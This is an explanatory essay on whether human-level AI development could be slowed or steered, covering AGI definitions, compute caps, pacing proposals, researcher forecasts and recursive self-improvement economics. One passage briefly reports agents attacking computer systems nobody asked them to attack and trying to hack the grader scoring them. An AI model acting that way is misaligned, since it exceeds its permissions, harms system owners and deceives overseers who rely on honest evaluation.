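# Whether and How the Development of Human-Level AI Could Be Slowed or Guided

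## What human-level AI is, and what slowing or guiding it means

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, at least as well as they do it. Several companies are trying to build it. People who study the field disagree about how near it is, and some claim that it already exists. They also disagree about whether the world should slow its development, and whether it could. The debate over slowing down intensified in 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. More than 1,300 employees of American AI companies also signed a letter asking governments to prepare ways to slow it, according to Fist and Khan in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*. People in this debate often use "human-level" and "slow down" to mean different things, so it helps to define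 the terms first.

### Human-level AI, AGI and superintelligence

Human-level AI is more commonly called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Mark Gubrud first used the term in a 1997 paper, and writers have since defined it in many ways. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes a stricter definition from Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, which requires an AI to perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. Many other writers would call that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work.

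*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) replaced the single threshold with a series of levels. An "Emerging" general system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most non-physical tasks, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. At the highest level, superintelligence, the system outperforms everybody. Morris and colleagues think that "Competent" best fits most older definitions of AGI, and that "Exceptional" is a better fit for the one in OpenAI's charter.

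Whether GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, counts as AGI depends on whether the definition requires reliable skill as well as breadth. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that year that models of its generation were already AGI, because they could discuss a wide range of topics and handle many kinds of task in many languages. Morris and colleagues rated the same generation "Emerging" because, although good enough at short essays and simple code, it was too weak at mathematics and factual accuracy. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, and scores GPT-4 at 27%.

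Those scores are old now. The same paper already gave GPT-5 57%, and developers have released much stronger models since. But better models don't remove the mismatch between yardsticks. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against five families of definition. Only the family based on task performance supported it. (He chose and scored the definitions himself, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so this is a demonstration more than a measurement.)

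Whether a system counts as human-level depends heavily on two choices in the definition. The first is which people to compare it with. Morris and colleagues use adults who have the relevant skill, whereas *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. A system could beat the median adult at drafting a contract and still lose to the median lawyer. The second choice is whether to measure what a system can do or what it actually does in the economy. If a definition requires machines to have replaced workers, a system that can do the work doesn't qualify as long as the law keeps it out of the workplace. These choices matter for any attempt at control because a rule that took effect "at AGI" would start at very different times under different definitions.

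### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. It is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Companies guard the weights because anyone who copies them has a copy of the model.

Development begins with pretraining. The developer feeds the network an enormous quantity of text and adjusts the weights, a little at a time, so that it gets better at predicting the next piece. The usual measure of success is perplexity, the exponential of the average "surprise":

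perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log pᵢ )

Here N is the number of pieces of text and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as someone choosing among ten equally likely continuations, so a lower perplexity is better. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants the industry to use perplexity, alongside other tests, to set common limits.

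Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and pretraining takes up a great deal of it. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is six operations per weight per piece of text, so a model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion pieces of text needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Developers can get a better model by using more compute or through algorithmic progress, which means finding methods that reach the same capability with less compute. Algorithmic progress weakens any limit that counts only operations, because developers can build more capable models without exceeding it.

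Reinforcement learning follows pretraining, the text-prediction stage. The developer sets the model tasks, scores its attempts, and adjusts the weights to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. This later training can teach a model to act as well as to write. For example, OpenAI trained its 2025 models o3 and o4-mini to reason about when and how to use tools, according to its *introducing o3 and o4 mini*.

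Releasing a model is a separate decision from developing it. A company can sell access through an app, publish the weights for anyone to run, or keep the model to itself. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, according to *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. Their staff can use the models in the meantime.

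Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. High scores in training do not guarantee alignment. Amodei cites a July 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader scoring them.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems helping to build more capable successors, with less and less human involvement. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) quotes Amodei describing it as a spectrum. At the mild end, companies have used models for years to write data-filtering code and make calculations on their chips more efficient. At the far end, each model would build the next without human intervention or understanding. Amodei says AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon. The further a company moves along the spectrum, the more its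 speed of development depends on the models it already has in house.

### What people mean by slowing

"Slowing AI" covers at least six measures, which differ in what they stop and in what would end them.

| Measure | What it stops or slows | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | All training or development of a defined class of models, for a time | A date, or a decision to resume |
| Pacing | The growth of capabilities, which continues at a rate that safety work can match | No fixed end; the rate can change |
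| Cap on size | Training runs above a set amount of compute; smaller runs go on | A higher ceiling |
| Conditional halt | Nothing, until a model shows a stated danger; then work on stronger models | Evidence of adequate safeguards |
| Permanent ban | All development of a defined class of models | Nothing: it has no end date and no exit condition |
| Slower deployment | The release or spread of models that already exist | Approval by the developer or a regulator |

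Only slower deployment concerns models that developers have already built, so people could go on using today's systems under the other five. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that researches careers and global risks, points out that companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and ChatGPT would work as before. "Plan A", a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, relies on this. It would pause frontier research for a couple of years while existing AI kept driving economic growth, according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*.

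"Pacing" has the least settled meaning of these terms, so two people who both support it may want quite different laws. Amodei says that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and that companies should take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators to confirm that they do. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, uses the word for coordinated commitments among companies to slow capability development until safety research catches up. Fist, Khan and colleagues use it more narrowly in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They would first specify the point at which automated AI research becomes severely risky, and only past that point encourage companies to move resources away from the riskiest work. In the table's terms, that is closer to a conditional measure.

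Conditional halts depend on capability thresholds, which are measured levels of ability that developers may pass only after showing stated safeguards. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed a series of these, together with "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Limits that loosen as confidence in safety grows are not a permanent ban, even if they start out strict. Lifland's aim is also conditional. He wants to prevent existentially dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely, which he expects to take many years.

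Guiding, or steering, changes what developers build or who controls it. A rough way to tell it from slowing is to ask whether a measure could fully succeed even if capabilities kept growing exactly as fast as before. A steering measure could, for example by leading more researchers to build defences or by giving independent assessors access to a company's training process. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, distinguishes the two when he writes that developers need to "not only steer in the right direction, but also slow down enough". One decision can do both, though, as Anthropic's recent conduct shows.

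### Three test cases

**A company delays one large run while smaller research continues.** Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic has postponed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Its current models remain available. It is also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance frontier capabilities to alignment projects. The postponement pauses only one run at one company, while the staff moves are a form of steering.

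If Lifland is right, the postponement also counts as pacing, but only barely. His group estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because research and development continues in the meantime. He suspects the true figure is slightly higher. These numbers deserve caution because they come from one model, built by a group that wants a much stronger slowdown. It is easier to believe that capabilities are delayed by less than the full six weeks, since researchers who keep working can start the January run with better methods. The six weeks may still help with both of Amodei's stated aims, improving alignment and the security of the weights.

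**A law stops training above a compute threshold.** This is a cap on the computing power used to train a model, not on the model's abilities. If better methods halve the compute that some ability requires, a run just under the threshold can legally achieve what once took nearly twice that much. 80,000 Hours gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose early-2025 model rivalled the best American ones with, reportedly, a fraction of the computing power.

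A ceiling on training compute slows nobody if it is higher than every run companies plan. If it is lower than today's largest runs and is never raised, it permanently bans runs of that size, but it still does not ban human-level AI if someone finds a way to build it with less compute. If the law counts only pretraining, developers can shift compute to reinforcement learning to stay under the ceiling.

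**A developer trains a model but does not release it.** This slows deployment, but ChinaTalk says it "isn't pacing" because capabilities grow as fast as before. From outside, though, it can look like the most cautious of the three choices. It may well slow rivals who learn from released models, for instance by training their own systems on the outputs. But someone could still steal the unreleased model, and its owner can use it to help develop the next one.

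Restricting that last use changes the classification. Amodei proposes a "waiting period" of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which companies could not use a significantly stronger model to improve future ones. Lifland estimates that such a rule, applied to every incremental improvement from January 2027, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day version as an experiment. If it kept to this throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development, the delay would be about two weeks by the same modelling, several times what the postponed training run achieves. So a rule about internal use, which customers might never notice, can slow frontier AI development more than a publicized delay to a large training run.

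Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". These two claims need separate evidence. Whether AI *could* be slowed depends on who would obey a limit, whether anyone could detect a hidden training run, and how quickly better methods would make the limit less effective. Lifland's estimates are relevant to this question. Whether AI *should* be slowed depends on how much danger each month of delay would remove and what people would lose by waiting, including patients whose treatments would come later. It also depends on how to weigh that probable loss against an uncertain catastrophe, which no measurement can settle. Someone can therefore oppose a pause they think is enforceable, or want one they doubt any government could bring about. The two questions still affect each other, because a limit that only careful developers obey has different benefits and harms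 from one that binds everybody, so it helps to specify the measure before asking whether it is a good idea.

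## When researchers and company leaders expect human-level AI

Forecasts of human-level AI run from 2027 to the 2090s, partly because forecasters disagree about how fast the technology will improve and partly because they are predicting different things. These range from an AI that could replace a company's own researchers to machines that could do every job in the economy.

### The large surveys

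*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* draws on the longest-running survey of AI researchers. AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has put nearly the same questions to people who publish at top AI venues four times since 2016. Its main question is when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is more demanding than doing nearly all intellectual work, since it includes plumbing and surgery. AI Impacts turns each person's answers into a probability curve, averages the curves, and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%.

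| Survey | Respondents | 50% year: machines better at every task | 50% year: every occupation automatable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | late 2130s |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Survey respondents in 2022 put the first date only two years earlier than respondents in 2016 had (Grace, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, 2022). In 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT, respondents put it about twelve years earlier than in 2022 (AI Impacts, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

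AI Impacts published the fourth round in September 2026, 21 months after researchers answered it. It emailed 19,874 addresses and about 10% replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results. The survey probably under-represents staff of the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts found its names. The 2042 date therefore mostly reflects the views of researchers outside those companies, who answered before seeing any of the models of 2025 and 2026. I expect the same people would give an earlier date today, but nobody has asked them.

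The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports answers from spring 2026. The median expert expects AGI in 2050, and the median "superforecaster", someone with a strong record of predicting world events, expects it in 2047. AGI here means AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

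The 2050 figure assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel gives a median probability of 80%. The panel's chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore half of that, or roughly 40%, though medians from a group of people don't multiply exactly. The date by which the panel gives AGI a 50% chance overall must be later than 2050, so comparing 2050 directly with AI Impacts' 2042 understates the gap between the two surveys.

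Respondents to a third survey expected AGI much sooner. Cybernews, a technology news site, questioned 103 researchers in the first nine days of October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 22% thought that AGI already exists, and another 44% expected it within five years. The survey used a less demanding definition of AGI, the ability to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person. Yet 52% thought that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, so a good number of respondents must expect one soon. With so few respondents, the survey is better evidence of how divided researchers are than of when AGI will arrive.

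### How wording moves the date by decades

The October 2023 respondents gave even odds that machines could beat people at every task by 2047, but that they could do every occupation only by 2116, as Korzekwa and co-authors report in the peer-reviewed version of the survey. These dates, shown in the last two columns of the table above, should be close together, because an occupation consists of tasks and both questions concern what will be feasible, not what employers will adopt. In the 2024 round the gap was still 56 years.

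AI Impacts puts each question to a different random group, so the gap doesn't mean that anyone contradicted themselves. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large, though differences in the definitions may explain some of it. What people are asked beforehand may also matter. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the occupation version first asks people to consider particular jobs. Someone who has just thought about a surgeon's work may notice obstacles that "every task" doesn't bring to mind.

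AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends pooling the two groups and giving a range. For the 2023 answers, this gives a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The range is much harder to quote than "2047", but it shows the uncertainty more honestly. The direction of change is more reliable than either date, since forecasts for both versions of the question moved earlier in each of the last two rounds.

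Wording also led to a misreading of a forecast by the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a technology writer, reported that the average expert saw only a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The panel had instead estimated what share of its own members would say in 2030 that events most resembled the rapid scenario. A panelist could be sure that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The Institute corrected its report after a reader's criticism, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

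### Forecasters who revise as evidence arrives

In 2020, members of Metaculus, a forecasting website, expected general AI to be about fifty years away. By 2025, they expected it in the early 2030s. Under the site's main question on general AI, a system must be able to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test and assemble a complicated model car, so software that could do every office job but couldn't control a robot would not count.

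The AI Futures Project has moved its dates both earlier and later. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. They later added a note that 2027 was the year they thought most likely, though their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's own median at publication was 2028, according to Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten.

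AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) then put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. By April 2026 the group had partly reversed this change. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term means an AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead again shortened their forecasts slightly in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

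A much larger revision came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human ones without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, a closer match to human-level AI, will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group, had given the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

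The main cause was a report from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive model from August had given less than a 4% chance of that by November.

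They then used several methods to forecast when the superhuman researcher would arrive. The runs of their model that matched the new factor gave a median of February 2027. Simpler extrapolations, which mostly ignore any further speed-up from automation, gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The agreement is less reassuring because most of these methods rely on measurements or staff reports from one company. Anthropic also redacted the most important evidence in METR's report as commercially sensitive, so outsiders can't check it.

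Other people who take the report seriously draw a weaker conclusion. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. But if there is no slowdown, he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

### Company leaders and sceptics

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. These predictions refer to different milestones.

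**Dario Amodei** said in January 2025 that AI could surpass human intelligence by 2027. He prefers the term "powerful AI", which his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* defined as a system smarter than a Nobel prizewinner across most relevant fields. He bases this forecast on the steady gains from larger training runs and, increasingly, on the use of models to help build their successors.

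**Sam Altman**, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI as traditionally understood. He gave no date for AGI and said that OpenAI was turning its attention to superintelligence.

**Jakub Pachocki**, OpenAI's chief scientist, talks about automating research instead. In October 2025 he and Altman set March 2028 as the target for an AI that could carry out research projects on its own. This is an engineering goal, so missing it would not necessarily mean they were wrong about what is possible. Pachocki and **Jack Clark**, a co-founder of Anthropic, both co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which discusses what could follow if such automation works.

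**Demis Hassabis**, who runs Google DeepMind, said in a July 2025 interview that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, including the ability to invent new scientific theories, and thinks current models are too inconsistent to qualify.

**Elon Musk** predicted an AI smarter than any single human by the end of 2025.

The best-known sceptics think human-level AI will require different methods, not just more time. **Yann LeCun**, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that models trained mainly to predict text can't plan well because they lack an internal model of the physical world. He concludes that more of the same training will never produce human-level AI. **Gary Marcus**, a cognitive scientist, thinks neural networks will stay unreliable until developers combine them with explicit symbolic reasoning. In late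 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, that AI would manage fewer than eight of ten demanding tasks, such as writing books good enough for a Pulitzer, by the end of 2027.

**Andrej Karpathy**, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. By AGI he meant agents that could work like an employee, and he said that current agents still couldn't keep learning on the job. **Toby Ord**, an Oxford philosopher, argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning needs enormous increases in compute for each further gain, so progress may slow when companies can no longer afford the next increase.

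Most of these statements predate METR's November report. The faster research it describes is evidence against Ord's expectation of a slowdown, at least so far. It has little bearing on LeCun's claim, because a company could do research twice as fast using an approach that doesn't lead to human-level AI.

### What 25 researchers said in interviews

Surveys give dates but little of the reasoning behind them. To learn that reasoning, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of those interviewed worked at frontier AI companies, four had left one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits. The interviewers asked about AI systems that contribute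 meaningfully to building frontier models, and about an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI builds a better one faster than the last did, until the process no longer needs people.

Seventeen participants described much the same sequence: AI gets very good at coding, then takes over parts of research, then runs whole research projects. Researchers at the frontier companies mostly thought steady improvement would be enough to get there, whereas academics more often saw obstacles that would need new ideas. Fifteen participants, optimists and sceptics alike, distinguished carrying out an experiment from choosing one worth running, and many of them expected the choice to be harder for AI. One doctoral student pointed out that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which ideas will matter.

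One company researcher projected that models would be able to do coding tasks that take a person roughly 40 hours by spring 2027. At the time of the estimate, models could do tasks that take a person an hour or two, and that length was doubling about every four months. Reaching 40 hours would take five more doublings.

Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Many also expected companies to keep models capable of this for their own use, where the public would not see it happen. Field and colleagues give the count as 17 of 25 in their abstract, but their results section gives it as half of the 20 who clearly addressed the question.

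The interviewers also asked about red lines, limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments. Participants disagreed about them, and even supporters saw problems. A vague line such as "autonomous self-improvement" is hard to measure, but a precise one, such as a test score, may no longer track the danger. One company researcher thought verification would be a nightmare. Another participant worried that a line drawn too early would block useful work and one drawn too late would do nothing. A former company researcher nonetheless called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", because a crude rule is at least visible to everyone. Transparency was more popular. Participants suggested compulsory reports on how far a company has automated its research and more outside visibility into the models it uses internally.

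These results are better evidence of which arguments researchers make than of how common each argument is. The study recruited ten of its 25 participants through personal networks or other participants' recommendations, and seven because they had published related work. One person identified the themes, and an AI model sorted participants into positions for the charts. The interviews took place more than a year before METR's report, so some of the academics may have changed their minds since.

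### How earlier forecasts fared, and who makes them

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five prominent predictions by September 2026 and counted one as correct, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It marked Musk's prediction as a miss, along with Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The oldest miss was AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. Five predictions are far too few to rank the forecasters. The site also picks the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than most, and whether agents "joined the workforce" is a matter of judgement.

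Careful forecasters have often made the opposite mistake and expected AI to progress too slowly. In each new AI Impacts survey, respondents have given an earlier date for machines that beat people at every task. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Assessments of the *AI 2027* scenario have reversed since it was published. *AI 2027*'s own earlier assessment, discussed in a comment thread at Second Thoughts, put AI's boost to research at just 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that point. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought the boost was five months ahead of the scenario. Either the boost grew very suddenly between the two estimates, or one of them is badly off.

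The people making these predictions also have interests that may affect what they say. A start-up founder told Field and colleagues that the labs must raise another $20 billion every year, and predicting that AGI will arrive soon helps them do so. People who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to take jobs at the labs. Academics face the opposite pressure. One doctoral student said that talk of an intelligence explosion could get you "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys, too, may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field.

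Forecasters who want a slowdown are not neutral either. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause in the same post that predicts a superhuman researcher in 2027. METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access, although this would more obviously tempt it to play down alarming findings than to exaggerate them. The group is also small. Mother Jones quotes warnings from Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, and his wife, Ajeya Cotra of METR. When several members of the group shorten their forecasts in the same week after reading the same report, their changes are closer to one piece of evidence than to several.

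All this is a reason to give more weight to forecasters who state a milestone precisely, publish their method and record their misses, though it doesn't show that any particular date is wrong. The AI Futures Project's failures are easy to list because it follows all three practices.

### Why the date matters for the choice of restraint

Some ways of slowing AI take much longer to put in place than others. A company can postpone a training run within days. A law usually takes months or years, and a treaty often takes longer. States spent years negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which then took another twenty months to come into force after they began signing it in July 1968. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, a treaty on that schedule would come too late unless something else held development back first. Lifland and colleagues therefore want the companies to pause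 together, with an international agreement to follow.

If human-level AI arrived in the 2040s, governments would have time to negotiate and to build ways of checking compliance. But a strict limit imposed today would be a burden for many years before the danger arrived, and better methods would have more time to weaken any cap on compute. Companies would also have to maintain voluntary restraint through changes of management and many rounds of fundraising.

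Since nobody can determine which case applies, a policy that works in only one of them is risky. Mowshowitz objects both to plans that need more time than 2027 allows and to plans that fail if nothing decisive happens that year. Measures that take effect when a model shows a specified ability depend less on dates, but someone must detect that ability in time. If the participants who expected companies to keep their strongest models in-house are right, outsiders will need access to those models before release.

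## What sets the speed of AI progress

AI progress depends on training compute and on better methods, so if a measure slows only one of these, progress can continue through the other. How long the measure delays progress depends on how compute and methods combine, and on how much of the research into better methods AI can do itself.

### Effective compute

Effective compute, E, combines both inputs:

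E = C × A

C is training compute. A is algorithmic efficiency, or how much a developer gets out of each operation compared with some starting year. If a new method reaches last year's result with a third of the operations, A has tripled. If C grows fivefold in a year and A grows threefold, their product, E, grows 15-fold.

Those rates are close to the historical ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that pretraining methods have become about three times as efficient each year.

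Now freeze the size of training runs for a year and let research on methods continue. C stays where it was, A triples, and E grows threefold. This is more than a fifth of normal progress, because capabilities tend to rise by a similar amount each time effective compute doubles, however large it already is. The fair comparison is between logarithms:

ln 3 / ln 15 ≈ 1.10 / 2.71 ≈ 41%

A year under the freeze therefore brings about as much progress as five ordinary months.

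The same arithmetic works with doubling times. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) combines a seven-month doubling in computing power with an eight-month doubling in efficiency, so effective compute doubles about every 3.7 months (1/7 + 1/8 ≈ 1/3.7). This is slower than the three months in the example above because Lermen uses the world's total AI computing capacity, which grows more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs.

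The growth of A is much less certain than that of C, because nobody can observe it directly. Researchers infer it from how much less compute newer models need to match older ones. The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, and covers only pretraining. Cunningham and colleagues list several other estimates, including two meant to cover the whole development process. The last column below assumes that C would otherwise have grown fivefold.

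| What the estimate covers | Growth of A per year | Progress left in a year with C frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small runs | 1.5× | 20% |
| Pretraining, frontier runs | 2.5× | 36% |
| Pretraining, historical average | 3× | 41% |
| Whole process, lower estimate | 3.5× | 44% |
| Whole process, higher estimate | 10× | 59% |

### Research on methods needs compute too

All these percentages are for a case in which A keeps growing at its usual rate while C stays fixed. But researchers need computing power to test new methods, because they do so by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The other 90% went to experiments and other training that never fed directly into a public product. A freeze on the size of the largest runs would not affect most of that work, whereas a freeze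 on all research compute would slow A as well as C.

Even with plenty of small experiments, A might grow more slowly under a freeze, because some methods help large runs much more than small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. They compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with the earlier LSTM networks. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

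Extrapolating to the scale of compute used in 2023 gives an estimated total efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012. On a log scale, 88% of this gain came from two innovations whose benefits grow with compute: the transformer, and a better balance between model size and training data. A developer limited to training runs of 10¹⁶ operations would have gained only about 20-fold.

Some of the apparent improvement in methods therefore comes from larger runs getting more out of existing methods, and a freeze would stop that part. If the whole 88% disappeared in the worked example, A would grow by a factor of 3^0.12, or 14%, and the frozen year would bring about 5% of normal progress instead of 41%.

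That is probably too low. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated a long way, from models with fewer than 30 million weights, and researchers might well find new methods during a freeze that help at existing sizes. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and colleagues had looked for the same kind of effect in historical data and judged it negligible. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because runs kept growing. If runs stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that suit the existing size. A figure between 5% and 41% seems more plausible than either end.

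If a limit did cover experiments, companies could try to make up for it with more researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well that would work. They collected 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and estimated the elasticity of substitution between research compute and staff from how the ratio of the two changed as compute became cheaper relative to salaries. If the elasticity is above 1, extra researchers can make up for missing compute, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress however many researchers are added.

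Whitfill and Wu's basic version gave 2.58, which would mean companies could get around a limit on research compute fairly easily. A second version, which counted how many experiments near the size of a frontier model each company could afford, gave roughly zero, which would mean extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Because Whitfill and Wu had almost no data on research compute, both versions assume that it was always a third of training compute, which is hard to reconcile with the OpenAI estimate above. They warn that the second result could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed over time. It is therefore unclear whether a limit on research compute would hold back progress in methods permanently or only until companies hired more people.

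### When AI research speeds itself up

Recursive self-improvement can make A grow faster, because better models do more of the research into new methods. But discoveries also get harder, because researchers make the easiest ones first. Progress accelerates by itself only if the first effect is stronger.

Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that doubling A doubles the amount of research it can do. Each doubling of A then takes less time than the last if it requires less than twice as much work, and more time if it requires more than twice as much. For example, suppose the first doubling takes ten months. If each doubling requires 1.6 times as much work as the last, the second takes eight months and the third 6.4. If each requires 2.5 times as much, the second takes 12.5 months and the third almost 16.

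Economists express this as a return, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The loop accelerates if r is above 1, and r is about 1.5 in the first case and 0.76 in the second.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, finds that AI software has probably improved faster than the number of researchers has grown, which puts r above 1. Eth and Davidson argue that once AI could do all the research, it might produce dramatically more advanced systems within months, without any new chips. A fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments at once, and each new generation of models takes months to train. But better methods also reduce the computing power that experiments and training runs need, so Eth and Davidson think the loop could get past both obstacles. If Whitfill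 and Wu's second version is right, the loop probably could not.

Estimates of r are close enough to 1 that small errors could reverse the conclusion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists central estimates of 0.83 from computer chess, about 1.2 from computer vision and 1.89 from language models. The paper also splits the condition into two requirements. AI has to take on a growing share of research tasks, or the tasks left to people will slow the rest. It also has to run on less and less computing power, or a fixed stock of chips will support too few AI researchers to cover all those tasks.

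The best estimates of the return are 3.45 for the first requirement and 1.07 for the second, which is barely above the threshold. In this model, lowering the second return by about 6% would stop the loop from sustaining itself. Both requirements hold in 49% of the simulations, but Tadepalli stresses that this figure is not a probability. The model leaves out the compute that experiments need, so it can't show whether a shortage of experiments would stop the loop first.

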